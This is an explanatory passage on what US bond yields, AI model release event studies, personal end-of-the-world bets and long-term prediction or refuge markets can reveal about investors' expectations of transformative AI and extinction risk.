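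Estimates from Chow and colleagues' model differ greatly depending on whether an analyst uses the level of the yield or its change. A yield of 3.19% is only 0.4 percentage points above the 2.8% that the model predicts without AI, which suggests less than a 10% chance of transformative AI within about twenty years. The yield has risen 1.6 percentage points since 2022, and if AI caused all of that rise, the chance would be between 20% and 45%.

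The rise could also reflect extinction risk alone. If investors saw no such risk in 2022, and nothing else changed, a rise of 1.6 percentage points would imply that they now see a 38% chance of extinction within thirty years. If the rise instead reflected only faster expected growth, the average slope from the comparison across countries would imply that investors now expect growth to be about three percentage points higher than they did in 2022.

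But in the March 2026 Mercatus Center interview, Halperin attributed the increase in rates since the pandemic mainly to monetary policy, as central banks fought inflation. He thought AI had probably contributed too, because technology firms were borrowing to build data centres. Meta alone had issued about $27 billion of bonds at once. This kind of borrowing raises interest rates even if the firms expect ordinary profits and nobody expects extinction. Large government deficits have the same effect, because the government competes with companies for the same savings.

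Later in 2026, rates rose again while the Federal Reserve was raising its own rate. Asianet Newsable's *US 10-Year Treasury Yield Soars To 24-Year High* lists inflation, energy prices during the war in the Middle East, and corporate debt from the AI boom as reasons for the increase in ordinary bond yields. But investors did not seem to expect high inflation to last. At the November auction, the gap between ordinary and inflation-linked yields was only 2.15 percentage points, although prices had risen 3.8% over the previous year. One analyst thought the small gap reflected turmoil in the bond market rather than what investors actually expected inflation to be. If so, the real yield may be higher than the real return investors would have wanted on a thirty-year loan in calmer conditions.

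Monetary policy explains short-term rates better than distant ones. At the end of 2022, the ten- and thirty-year yields were both 1.6%, so the forward rate for the years between them was also about 1.6%. By November 2026, this forward rate had risen 1.8 points to about 3.4%, while the ten-year yield had risen 1.2 points. Investors may expect AI to bring faster growth or greater danger after 2036, but they may equally expect large deficits to continue, or want more compensation for uncertainty about distant interest rates. Andrews and Farboodi found that long-term yields fell around the major AI releases of 2023 and 2024, which counts against the idea that news of more powerful AI was pushing them up.

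The ten-year yield still fits poorly with a widespread belief that AI will soon kill everyone. A 50% chance of extinction within ten years would add 6.9 percentage points to the yield. If all of the rise since 2022 came from extinction risk, it would correspond to an 11% chance. The yield was also higher in January 2000, when it reached 4.41% near the peak of the internet boom and few investors were thinking about extinction.

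## What US bond yields did around AI model releases

Inflation, government deficits and company borrowing all affect interest rates, so it is hard to tell how much AI contributes to their level. An event study reduces this problem by comparing price changes around chosen dates with price changes at other times. If bond yields regularly move when companies release new AI models, the movement may reflect what investors expect from AI.

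Andrews and Farboodi studied how US government bond yields moved around AI model releases. If more powerful AI made investors expect explosive growth or extinction, yields should have risen, but they fell. Investors may have expected slower growth or seen less danger of extinction, but the fall could also have other explanations.

### Thirty release dates

The July 2026 version of the study covers 30 dates from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to December 2025. Sixteen of the dates are in 2025. On each date, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major new version of its main AI model. Andrews and Farboodi chose these four companies because their models ranked near the top most consistently on Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

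They measured the change in yields from 30 trading days (about six weeks) before each release to 30 trading days after, then did the same with 15 days. The windows start early because outsiders sometimes see a model before the public does. For example, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had a version of GPT-4.5 a week before its release.

On average, yields fell by more than 10 basis points at some maturities and were still lower six weeks after a model's release. The decline began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, and most of it may have happened before the public saw the model. Early access to the model could explain this timing, but METR's early access was shorter than those two or three weeks.

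The windows also overlap. Thirty windows of 61 trading days add up to 1,830 days, but the whole period had only about 800, and an average day in 2025 falls in more than three windows. Andrews and Farboodi use a regression to separate the effects. If a day comes five days after one release and twenty days before another, the regression treats its yield change as the typical effect five days after a release plus the typical effect twenty days before one. This is accurate only if every release has the same effect, and Andrews and Farboodi call it an imperfect solution.

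### Could the fall be chance?

Yields move for many reasons, so thirty dates could show a pattern by luck. Andrews and Farboodi checked this in two ways.

The permutation test compares the yield change around the real release dates with the changes around 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates in each year as the real releases. If almost none of the random sets shows as large a fall, the real fall is unlikely to be due to chance. The test assumes that release dates are effectively random within a year, which would be wrong if companies hurry to release a model after a competitor does.

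The time-shift test allows for that. It keeps the release dates fixed and moves the whole history of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. It assumes instead that yields behave the same way throughout the period. It also needs 199 days of data after the last release, so it leaves out every release after 7 July 2025.

Both tests produce a p-value, the probability of a change at least this extreme if releases had no effect. For the ten-year Treasury yield with the 15-day window, the p-value is below 0.005 in the permutation test and 0.04 in the time-shift test. With the 30-day window, the p-values are 0.04 and 0.19.

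Testing many bonds makes a striking result more likely to appear by chance, so the p-values below include a correction for this. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Releases | Permutation, 15 days | Permutation, 30 days | Time shift, 15 days | Time shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 that brought AI forecasts forward | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
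| 13 that pushed AI forecasts back | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For all 30 releases together, only one of the four p-values is below 0.05, and it comes from the 15-day window, not the study's baseline 30-day window. To get a single figure for each test, Andrews and Farboodi suggest doubling the smaller of its two p-values, which allows for having tried two windows. That gives 0.08 for the permutation test and 0.16 for the time-shift test, so the evidence that yields respond to releases in general is only suggestive.

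### Good news and bad news about AI

A new model can also disappoint people. To separate good news from bad, Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. Forecasters there predict when somebody will announce the first general AI system, defined as one that can pass a demanding conversation test, control a robot and do well on tests of knowledge. The median forecast moved to an earlier date around the time of 17 releases and to a later date around the time of the other 13.

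Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases that brought forecasts forward. For these, three of the four corrected p-values are below 0.05. Doubling the smaller p-value gives 0.014 for the permutation test and 0.06 for the time-shift test. Around the other 13 releases, yields changed no more than they did around random dates.

A significant result in one group and not in the other doesn't prove that the groups differ, so Andrews and Farboodi also tested whether larger changes in the forecast came with larger changes in yields. They did in the 15-day window, where the rank correlation was 0.50 for ten-year Treasury yields and 0.61 for ten-year TIPS yields (corrected p = 0.003). In the 30-day window, the correlations dropped to about 0.15 and 0.22 (corrected p = 0.44).

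Other news could have caused the falls. For example, Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on 10 March 2023, four days before the release of GPT-4 and Claude 1, and bank failures often make investors buy government bonds. Leaving out any single date changes the results little. Without certain pairs or trios of dates, yields still fall around the good-news releases, but the fall is no longer statistically significant. Andrews and Farboodi also controlled for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of economic news. In another check, they drew the random dates only from days with other scheduled news, such as Federal Reserve meetings or Treasury auctions. The fall in long-term yields around good-news releases remained significant in both checks.

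Bad news about AI did not raise yields, although it should have if good news lowers them. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that the bad news was not really bad. Forecasters' answers to another Metaculus question, whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the 13 supposedly disappointing releases and by 1.3 points around the other 17. But those answers were consistently above 95% by autumn 2023 and had little room left to rise, so the comparison depends almost entirely on the earliest releases.

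### One movement, many readings

Andrews and Farboodi inferred beliefs from the fall in yields using a simple model and the forward rates implied by TIPS for 10 to 20 years ahead. The average release lowered these rates by 9.8 basis points compared with other dates. A fall that large occurred around random dates only about 1% of the time. The fall was roughly the same at each horizon, so greater uncertainty about growth probably did not cause it.

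In the model, the remaining explanations are related by

**change in r = change in δ + θ × change in g**

Here δ is the yearly probability of any extreme outcome after which money stops mattering, whether extinction or unlimited abundance. At a risk aversion of 2, many combinations fit the average fall of 9.8 basis points, or 0.098 percentage points, equally well:

| Change in yearly probability of an extreme outcome | Change in expected yearly growth | Change in r |
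|---|---|---|
| −0.098 | 0 | −0.098 |
| 0 | −0.049 | −0.098 |
| −0.050 | −0.024 | −0.098 |
| +0.100 | −0.099 | −0.098 |

The last row describes investors who became more afraid of extinction and more pessimistic about growth. So a fall in yields around a release doesn't show that investors thought extinction had become less likely. Even if the probability of an extreme outcome did fall, investors may have given up hope of abundance while remaining just as worried about extinction.

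Fear of a survivable disaster could also explain the fall in yields. At a risk aversion of 2, yields would fall by the same 9.8 basis points if investors' estimate of the yearly chance of losing a third of their consumption rose by 0.08 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi mention this possibility in a footnote, citing a paper by Andrew Chen.

The estimates become hard to believe when added up over all 30 releases. They amount to a fall of 2.9 percentage points in the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, or of about 1.5 points in expected growth. If extreme outcomes explain the entire change in yields, and nothing raised their probability between releases, investors in 2022 must have put that probability at 2.9% a year or more, since it can't fall below zero. That implies at least a 26% chance of extinction or unlimited abundance within a decade. A 1.5-point fall in expected growth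 would eliminate most of an ordinary 2% growth rate.

Yields rose over these years, so other news must have more than offset the falls around releases. PIMCO made its own count of AI release days and found that the changes in yields on those days add up to a fall of roughly 100 basis points. Without those changes, yields would have risen by 200 basis points. Borrowing by AI companies is one influence that pushes yields up, and Kitco's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) attributes part of that year's rise in Treasury yields to it.

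Andrews and Farboodi have become more cautious about what the falls mean. The study first appeared in July 2025 as *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025). The September 2025 draft covered 15 releases from 2023 and 2024, including some by the Chinese company DeepSeek. In that draft, Andrews and Farboodi concluded that the average release had lowered the yearly probability of "bliss" or "doom" by 0.208 percentage points, or expected growth by half as much at a risk aversion of 2. Andrews had expected to find rising growth expectations, if anything, according to MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*. (The article says that bond prices fell, but yields fell, which means that prices rose.)

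By July 2026 the estimate for each release had halved, and the abstract no longer mentioned growth expectations or existential risk. Andrews and Farboodi now say they cannot distinguish between the explanations with their data. They still conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously.

### Comparing Treasuries with TIPS

Andrews and Farboodi can test one reading directly. By their proof about price ratios, a change in the probability of extinction or unlimited abundance alone should not affect the price of an ordinary Treasury bond relative to a TIPS due on the same date. For bonds due in h years, the ratio of the two prices is

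((1 + Treasury yield) / (1 + TIPS yield))^(−h)

Suppose a twenty-year Treasury yields 4.5% and a twenty-year TIPS yields 2.2%, which gives a ratio of about 0.64. If both yields fall by 0.1 percentage points, the ratio hardly changes. If the TIPS yield falls by 0.1 points and the Treasury yield by 0.15, the ratio rises to about 0.65.

Around the 30 releases, the ratio changed little for short maturities and rose for long ones. Andrews and Farboodi call the rise "marginally significant" at maturities of nine years or more, which usually means a p-value below 0.10, with stronger significance at longer maturities. Yet they "strongly reject" the idea that changes in the probability of an extreme outcome caused the whole movement. This is too confident, because they report no correction for testing many maturities here, and they use the 30-day window, for which the fall in yields across all releases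 is not statistically significant after such a correction.

Even a very strong result would not rule out extinction risk as a cause of the fall in yields. In the example, a lower probability of extinction could explain the 0.1-point fall in both yields, and lower expected inflation could explain the additional 0.05-point fall in the nominal yield. The test would then correctly show that something besides extinction risk had changed, even though lower extinction risk caused the whole fall in the real yield. Andrews and Farboodi think investors may have lowered their long-term inflation forecasts around the releases.

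Even an unchanged ratio would not have shown whether investors fear extinction or expect slower growth, because lower expected growth also raises both prices by the same percentage if inflation doesn't depend on growth. The test is therefore much more informative about inflation than about that question.

### Who gets richer from AI

Yields could also fall if AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets. In Maresca's 2026 model of this shift, the people whose saving determines bond yields expect to become poorer, so they save more even though the economy grows faster.

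If releases raised the expected wealth of shareholders, share prices should probably have risen around them. In the 2026 data, the S&P 500 mostly moved as it did around random dates, although MIT Sloan reports that Andrews and Farboodi noticed modest increases in their earlier sample. Farboodi also says in that report that they have no specific evidence that AI enriches entrepreneurs at everyone else's expense. The size of the fall in yields is another difficulty. The abstract in Marginal Revolution calls the model's effect on yields "muted", but falls of about 10 basis points around each of 30 releases add up to about three percentage points.

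The economist Ricardo Caballero proposes a savings glut. In his paper *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2026), people who own capital save more as they get richer. Once the economy has settled down, the interest rate is

ρ / (1 + κW)

where W is the owners' wealth and κ is the strength of their wish to hold it. If ρ is 4% and κW is 1, the rate is 2%. Doubling the owners' wealth lowers the rate to 1.3%. In the January 2026 version, Caballero argued that most of the gains from AI go to these owners and so increase saving. Andrews and Farboodi cite that version as a possible explanation for the falls.

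But in the version of 15 July 2026, a week after theirs, the interest rate rises during the AI boom because companies need so much money to invest. It ends up lower only if companies have installed enough capital by the time investors lose their excessive optimism. This could explain a fall in yields on very long bonds, but it fits poorly with TIPS yields, which fell most at short maturities around the 17 releases that brought AI forecasts forward.

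### Safer government debt

Investors may also have decided that AI would improve the US government's finances. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, point out that faster growth raises tax revenue much more than it raises spending. They use Congressional Budget Office estimates that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points lower each year for a decade, the government would collect $572 billion less in revenue, while its mandatory spending, on programmes such as Social Security, would fall by only $43 billion.

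Kung and colleagues calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth would increase the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4%. If investors fully took this into account, yields would fall by about 70 basis points (101 elsewhere in the same post). Around the 17 releases in an earlier draft of Andrews and Farboodi's study, the ten-year yield fell by 9 basis points over fifteen days. At 70 basis points for each 0.1 points of growth, investors would have had to raise their growth forecasts by only 0.013 points a year for each release to produce that fall.

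In Andrews and Farboodi's simple model, a fall in yields of similar size implies a 0.049-point reduction in expected growth. If the fiscal explanation is right, investors became slightly more optimistic about growth, and their view of extinction need not have changed. A change of 0.013 points is also far too small to show that they expect AI to transform the economy.

Andrews and Farboodi tested this explanation using credit default swaps, which are insurance that pays out if a borrower defaults. If AI made a US default less likely, this insurance should have become cheaper around releases, but the price of five-year insurance mostly moved as it did around random dates. Safer government debt should also have widened the gap between the yields on company bonds and Treasuries, but the gap did not widen around the good-news releases.

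The swaps are good evidence that investors' fear of outright default did not fall, but Kung and colleagues attribute the predicted fall in yields to causes other than default: lower expected inflation, a smaller premium for holding long-term bonds, and a greater willingness to accept low yields on debt that is easy to trade. A default swap would not pay out if inflation reduced a bond's value.

Inflation expectations provide a better test of this explanation, and the results are mixed. Around the 17 good-news releases, the gap between Treasury and TIPS yields narrowed at long maturities, which fits the explanation. But the gap also narrowed around the 13 bad-news releases, when the explanation implies that investors should have become more worried about the government's finances. Lower expected inflation also can't explain why TIPS yields fell, since TIPS payments already rise with prices.

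### Open models

Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found a pattern that is hard to reconcile with most of these explanations. Anyone can download and modify open-weight models, such as those from Meta or DeepSeek, whereas companies keep the inner workings of closed models secret. Almost all the models in Andrews and Farboodi's study are closed. Björkegren studied 24 closed releases and 23 open ones, using a 15-day window.

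| Change by 15 days after release, in basis points | Closed models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Thirty-year Treasury yield | −13 to −18 | +11 to +15 |
| Thirty-year TIPS yield | −7 to −10 | +7 to +9 |

Across all the releases combined, the effect on yields was close to zero. If the simple model is right, investors' beliefs about growth and extinction may not have changed much overall.

The evidence that yields moved differently around open and closed model releases is stronger than the evidence that they rose around open ones. For thirty-year Treasuries, the difference has a p-value below 0.01, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 for the rise. Björkegren could not distinguish the rise from zero using only the releases from 2023 and 2024.

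Forecasts of general AI moved by similar amounts around open and closed releases, so news about AI's capabilities alone should not move yields in opposite directions. Investors may think open models are more dangerous because users can remove their safeguards. They may instead expect open models to spread the gains from AI more widely, or to lead more companies to borrow and invest. Any of these beliefs could raise yields. Open and closed releases may also have happened to coincide with different economic news.

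Björkegren confirmed that yields fall around releases of closed models, but found no meaningful difference between releases that brought AI forecasts forward and those that pushed them back. That comparison combined open and closed models, so opposite effects in the two groups could have hidden a difference. Among closed models alone, yields fell more when forecasts moved earlier, but the estimates are extremely imprecise. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their own sample, yields still fell around good-news releases, but the result was less statistically significant.

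Neither Björkegren's study nor PIMCO's count is fully independent confirmation, because both examine yields in the same market around many of the same releases. AI models released since December 2025 would be a better test, because nobody could have chosen the dates, windows or methods after seeing how yields responded to them.

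## Loans and prediction markets on the end of the world

A contract written to measure the risk of extinction might do so better than government bonds, which governments issue to raise money. Prediction markets already sell contracts on elections and wars. Each contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. People read the price as a probability, so 22 cents suggests a 22% chance.

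Suppose an exchange offers two shares on human extinction within thirty years. One pays $1 if humanity goes extinct and the other pays $1 if it survives. The extinction share is worth nothing, like insurance against extinction, because nobody would be left to collect. The survival share is worth the same as a safe bond that promises $1 on the same date, because lenders can also collect only if humanity survives.

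| Chance of extinction within 30 years | Extinction share | Survival share | Safe bond promising $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 52 cents | 52 cents |
| 10% | 0 | 47 cents | 47 cents |
| 50% | 0 | 26 cents | 26 cents |

Dividing the price of the survival share by the price of the bond gives 100% in every row, because extinction risk, like impatience, lowers both prices equally.

A trader might buy an extinction share hoping to resell it to someone more worried about extinction. But the last holder gets nothing, so traders who foresee this will not buy it, even to resell.

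### Paying the pessimist first

The economist Garett Jones suggested a way round the problem in 2012, which the forum post *Betting on bad futures* explains with an example. Alice believes that the world will end in a year, and Bob doesn't. Bob pays Alice now, so that she can enjoy the money before then. If the world survives, she pays him back a larger sum.

In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made a bet of this kind with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the danger that AI will destroy humanity. Under the terms Caplan (2017) published, he paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless "nonaligned AI" ends the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface on that date. The debt passes to Yudkowsky's main heir if that person inherits more than $200 from him.

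Doubling money in 13 years takes a real return of 5.3% a year, continuously compounded. Caplan gives 5.5%, which is the same return compounded annually. At a safe real rate of 2%, $100 would grow to $130 by 2030. A 65% chance of receiving $200 is worth the same as a certain $130, so the loan breaks even at a 35% chance of extinction.

A repayment of $200 on a $100 loan shows at most that the lender puts the chance of extinction below 35% and the borrower puts it above 35%. Suppose the lender thinks the chance is 1% and the borrower thinks it is 50%. The lender will accept any repayment above $131, and the borrower will agree to any repayment below $259. They could settle on $140, $200 or $240, depending on who bargains better.

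Even those limits hold only if both people could otherwise earn or borrow at 2%, and if repayment is certain as long as the world survives. The table gives the chance of extinction at which Caplan's loan breaks even under other assumptions.

| Real return available elsewhere | If repayment is certain | If there is a 10% chance of default |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35% | 28% |
| 3% | 26% | 18% |
| 4% | 16% | 7% |
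| 5% | 4% | The loan loses money even with no extinction risk |

Several of Caplan's readers made this point. One thought the most important uncertainty was whether both men, or their estates, would remember the bet and bother to settle it. Another suggested that Yudkowsky's creditworthiness might depend on his devotion to the subject of AI risk. Caplan also can't easily sell his claim if he needs the money before 2030, and lenders normally want extra return for that.

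Yudkowsky's position is no easier to interpret. If his cheapest other loan would have cost 5.3% after inflation, he could have accepted Caplan's terms without believing there was any danger. If he expected AI either to kill everyone or to make everyone rich, he would hardly mind repaying $200 once he was rich.

Yudkowsky made the bet to exploit Caplan's "amazing bet-winning ability", not to make money. He explained in a comment that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016 while Caplan kept winning his, so he asked Caplan to bet on the survival of the world. He added that the bet did not necessarily represent a strong view about the probability of the world ending. Caplan called it primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

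Nobody else tried to make the same bet with Caplan until 2026. Caplan (2026) reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that he has paid Greg Colbourn $250 and will receive $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to 1 January 2030. Because the money doubles in less than four years, the loan breaks even if the chance of extinction is about 46%, assuming that safe bonds return 2% a year and that repayment is certain if the world survives. This is equivalent to a hazard of about 15% a year, compared with 3.3% for the 2017 bet.

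Colbourn had other reasons to bet. He made a separate €10,000 bet that AI would kill everyone, and the discussion under *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€* quotes him saying that its "signalling value" was important. He wanted to show how serious he was and thought a smaller sum would have less impact. Someone who values the publicity will accept worse terms than their estimate of the probability alone would justify.

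Caplan says he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the final years. He thinks they would borrow if they took their own view seriously. This is a fair challenge to anyone nearly certain of doom, but not to people with more moderate fears. A 10% chance of extinction over 13 years justifies paying only about 0.8 percentage points a year above the safe rate, and few personal loans have rates that low.

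### A cause that makes no difference

Under the terms of Caplan and Yudkowsky's bet, Yudkowsky wins only if AI that humans don't control ends the world. If anything else kills everyone, Caplan technically wins.

| What happens before 2030 | Who wins on paper | What Caplan receives |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives | Caplan | $200 |
| Uncontrolled AI ends the world | Yudkowsky | Nothing |
| Somebody deliberately ends the world with AI they control | Caplan | Nothing |
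| A pandemic kills everyone | Caplan | Nothing |

If a pandemic killed everyone, nobody would be left to repay Caplan or enforce the debt. He noticed this and wrote that he would have offered the same odds on the end of the world from any cause. Somebody who feared only pandemics should also have been willing to borrow on the same terms as somebody who equally feared only AI. As with bonds, the separate risks affect the terms only through their total.

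Naming a cause does make a difference when people survive it. One of Caplan's readers paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and is due $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates nonaligned superintelligent AI and the world is not destroyed. The chance of winning such a bet is the chance that the AI arrives multiplied by the chance that people then survive it. Suppose the chance of winning is 1%. The AI could have a 2% chance of arriving and a 50% chance of killing everyone if it does, which makes the risk of extinction from AI 1%. It could also have a 50% chance of arriving and a 98% chance of killing everyone if it does, which makes the risk 49%.

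### Money locked up for decades

Long-term prediction markets can be misleading even when the event is harmless. Someone betting against an event priced at 10 cents has to buy a "no" share for 90 cents, which pays $1 if the event doesn't happen. The profit is 11% if the market settles in a year, but only about 1% a year if it settles in ten, and a bank account may pay more than that.

Suppose the exchange pays no interest on the 90 cents and money earns 4% a year elsewhere. If everyone knows that an event is impossible, betting against it still doesn't pay until its price p rises above

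**p = 1 − e^(−0.04T)**

where T is the number of years until the market settles.

| Years until settlement | Highest price of an impossible event before betting against it pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 cents |
| 5 | 18 cents |
| 10 | 33 cents |
| 30 | 70 cents |

For an event that might happen, there is a range of prices at which nobody can expect to gain by trading. If the true chance is 10% and the market settles in ten years, a "yes" share is a good investment only below 7 cents, and a "no" share only when the "yes" price is above 40 cents. Enthusiasts could push the "yes" price to 35 cents, and no profit-seeking trader would have a reason to push it back. Likewise, a thirty-year extinction share could trade at 60 cents even though its owner can never collect anything.

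Exchanges can reduce the problem by paying interest on the money that traders have tied up. Kalshi, a US exchange, began doing this in 2024, for open positions as well as idle cash, at about 4% a year. Polymarket, its largest competitor, introduced a 4% yearly reward in 2025 for holding positions in selected long-term markets. Both companies can change the rate, and even a rate slightly below what traders could earn elsewhere distorts prices over a long period. If an exchange pays 3% when money earns 4% elsewhere, a $1 contract on an impossible event thirty years away can still cost 26 cents. Traders also have to trust that the exchange will still exist when the market settles.

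Paying interest removes one error from the price of an extinction share, but the price still doesn't reflect the risk of extinction. If the exchange paid the full market rate and traders trusted it completely, the "no" share would be as good as a safe bond. Traders would then sell the extinction share until its price reached zero, however dangerous the world was.

Evidence on ordinary events fits this account of long-term markets. *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013) examined a large set of past trades. Prices close to settlement matched the frequency of events reasonably well. Further from settlement, contracts on unlikely events were priced too high and contracts on likely events too low. Most contracts settle within a few years, so there is little evidence about markets that run for several decades.

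Any extinction contract that people survive to settle will settle as "no", so past settlements can't show whether such contracts were priced correctly. The forum post *Futarchy, xrisks and near misses* argues that markets do little to correct beliefs about these risks. People who overestimate the danger lose money whenever a deadline passes safely, while people who underestimate it never lose money for their mistake.

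### Betting on smaller catastrophes

Bettors could still collect on a contract about a catastrophe that most people would survive. In March 2026 Polymarket briefly offered contracts on whether a nuclear weapon would detonate by the end of March, by the end of June, or before 2027. According to the Daily Dot, the company posted on X that there was a 22% chance of a detonation by the end of the year.

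Some of that price could be due to traders having their money locked up for ten months without interest, so 22 cents is consistent with a true chance as low as 19%. The price may also have exceeded the true probability because money matters more after a disaster. Unless the contract excluded nuclear tests, it also covered events that would kill nobody.

Even if the 22% is accurate, estimating the risk of extinction from nuclear war also requires the chance that a detonation leads to a full-scale war and the chance that such a war kills everyone. If those are 5% and 1%, the risk of extinction is 0.011%. If they are 30% and 10%, it is 0.66%, sixty times as high.

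Contracts could cover larger disasters to shorten this extrapolation, and the record of past disasters might supply the rest. For many types of disaster, severity seems to follow a power law, as the economist Robin Hanson noted in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007). This means that the chance of a disaster killing more than a share s of humanity is proportional to s^(−α), where a larger α makes extreme disasters rarer. Suppose a contract implies a 0.5% yearly chance of a disaster that kills at least 1% of people. Extending the power law from 1% to everyone gives very different answers for different values of α:

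| α | Share of these disasters that would kill everyone | Yearly chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 10 | 0.05% |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 0.005% |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.00005% |

Hanson writes that when α is below 1, as it is for wars and earthquakes, the law predicts that most of the expected harm comes from events that kill most people on Earth. But no earthquake could kill that many people, so for earthquakes the law must stop holding at some smaller death toll. Wars might depart from the law in either direction. A few people in remote places could survive a war that killed everyone else, or the loss of trade and cooperation could kill survivors years later, after a contract on the number of deaths had already settled.

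Caplan has another long-term bet with Holden Karnofsky, who thinks AI may transform the world economy. According to Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if the economy changes dramatically enough by the end of 2044. The bet isn't specifically about danger, because Karnofsky is undecided about whether the change would be good or bad. If he won, he could collect the money unless the change had killed everyone.

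People could also bet on what later forecasters will think. A contract might pay one cent in 2035 for each percentage point in forecasters' average estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100. *Bets on an Extreme Future* suggests betting on future bets, on the assumption that people closer to the event will know more. The contract can pay out because it settles before most of the danger arrives, but its price would show only what traders expect forecasters to say. It would also leave out the risk of extinction before 2035.

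### Tickets to a refuge

Hanson proposed selling refuge tickets, which would remain valuable much closer to the end of the world. In *Refuge Markets* he imagines a shelter in a mine, with enough food and power for years. Forty expert hunter-gatherers or subsistence farmers, ten technicians and thirty amateurs would live there at any time. It would open every six months for supplies and new residents. Each ticket would give an amateur the right to a place for a particular period, and people could trade tickets years in advance.

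Tickets would also become more expensive for ordinary reasons, such as rising wealth or lower interest rates, so Hanson pairs each refuge with a resort that offers a similar, fairly basic life without the protection. His indicator of danger is the number of resort tickets it takes to buy one refuge ticket. In *Compare Refuge, Resort* he pictures a cheap hotel near an airport with a refuge dug underneath. A shelter costing $2 million could hold 36 people for four years, at less than $14,000 per person per year.

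Suppose a week in either place is worth $500 in normal times. There is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that week, in which case a space in the refuge would be worth $1 million to the ticket holder. The protection adds $100, so a refuge ticket costs $600 and the ratio of the two prices is 1.2. The ratio would also be 1.2 if the chance were 1 in 100,000 and the space were worth $10 million. To infer the probability from the ratio, an analyst has to know how much people would pay for a better chance of survival, which depends partly on how rich they are. Changes in the ratio are easier to interpret, as long as that amount stays the same.

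Tickets could also provide some information about causes. Hanson suggests tickets that are valid only if, say, the US and Russia have just broken off diplomatic relations. If there is a 5% chance of that, such a resort ticket should cost about $25. If the matching refuge ticket costs $75, the price ratio is 3 instead of 1.2. With a refuge place worth $1 million, this implies a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster in the week after a break in relations, ten times the ordinary chance.

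Hanson would use the same method to judge policies, by comparing tickets valid only if a government starts a geoengineering programme with tickets valid only if it does not. But a government might start the programme because the climate had become unexpectedly dangerous. The ratio could then be higher with the programme even if the programme made everyone safer.

Hanson offers a partial solution to the problem that ticket holders might not reach the refuge in time. The refuge would sell several tickets for each place, with different priorities, and analysts would use their total price. He doesn't know how to correct for changes in the number of refuge places available locally. Administrators might also refuse to honour tickets, though Hanson argues that this would distort the comparison between policies only if a policy changed the chance of refusal. One of his readers expected those in power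 to confiscate the tickets in a serious crisis. Ticket sales would not cover the cost of the refuges, so somebody would have to subsidise the refuges to get the information and improve the chance of human survival.

A more basic limitation is that if the refuge works, humanity has not gone extinct. The tickets measure the risk of disasters that kill people outside the refuge and spare those inside. They are worth nothing in a disaster that also kills everyone in the refuge, such as an attack by AI that searched for survivors. Hanson suggests building refuges with several levels of protection, so that differences between ticket prices indicate how large a disaster people expect. This could extend the measurement to disasters that only people in the strongest refuge would survive. To estimate the risk of extinction, an analyst would still have to assume how often a disaster would kill everyone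 in that refuge too.

### What exchanges can list

Hanson expected refuge tickets to avoid anti-gambling laws because they are rights to a physical service. Cash bets on catastrophes have no such advantage, and platforms have disagreed about which ones to offer. In January 2026 most platforms refused direct bets on war, according to Bloomberg Government's *Polymarket’s War Bets Draw Lawmaker Backlash and Legal Scrutiny* (2026). Polymarket was the exception and offered contracts on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan and the Russian capture of Ukrainian cities. Traders had put more than $18 million into one of its markets on US strikes against Iran.

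The nuclear detonation market lasted only a few hours. The Block's *Polymarket removes nuclear detonation market after backlash* (2026) reports that critics feared people with secret information about military action could profit from it. Estimates of the amount traded range from $650,000 to nearly $1 million. Polymarket usually leaves old markets on its website, but 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026* reports that it removed all record of this one, which makes the prices harder to study. Rogelberg's *Polymarket apologizes after letting users bet on downed U.S. pilots in Iran* (2026) reports that in April the company removed a market on US pilots shot down in Iran and apologised.

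US law lets the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the derivatives regulator, block contracts involving war, terrorism or assassination if it finds them contrary to the public interest. In 2024 the CFTC proposed barring all such contracts, but it withdrew the proposal in February 2026 (CFTC, 2026). In June it proposed a replacement that relies on reviewing each contract instead (Federal Register, 2026).

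The June proposal gives several reasons why prices on war and terrorism might be poor estimates of risk. Governments keep much of the relevant information secret. People planning an attack could buy "no" shares to make it look unlikely. Officials with access to secrets might trade on them, and the CFTC had already charged a US service member with doing so before a military operation in Venezuela. But the agency is more favourable to a contract if banning it would probably drive trading to less regulated foreign markets.

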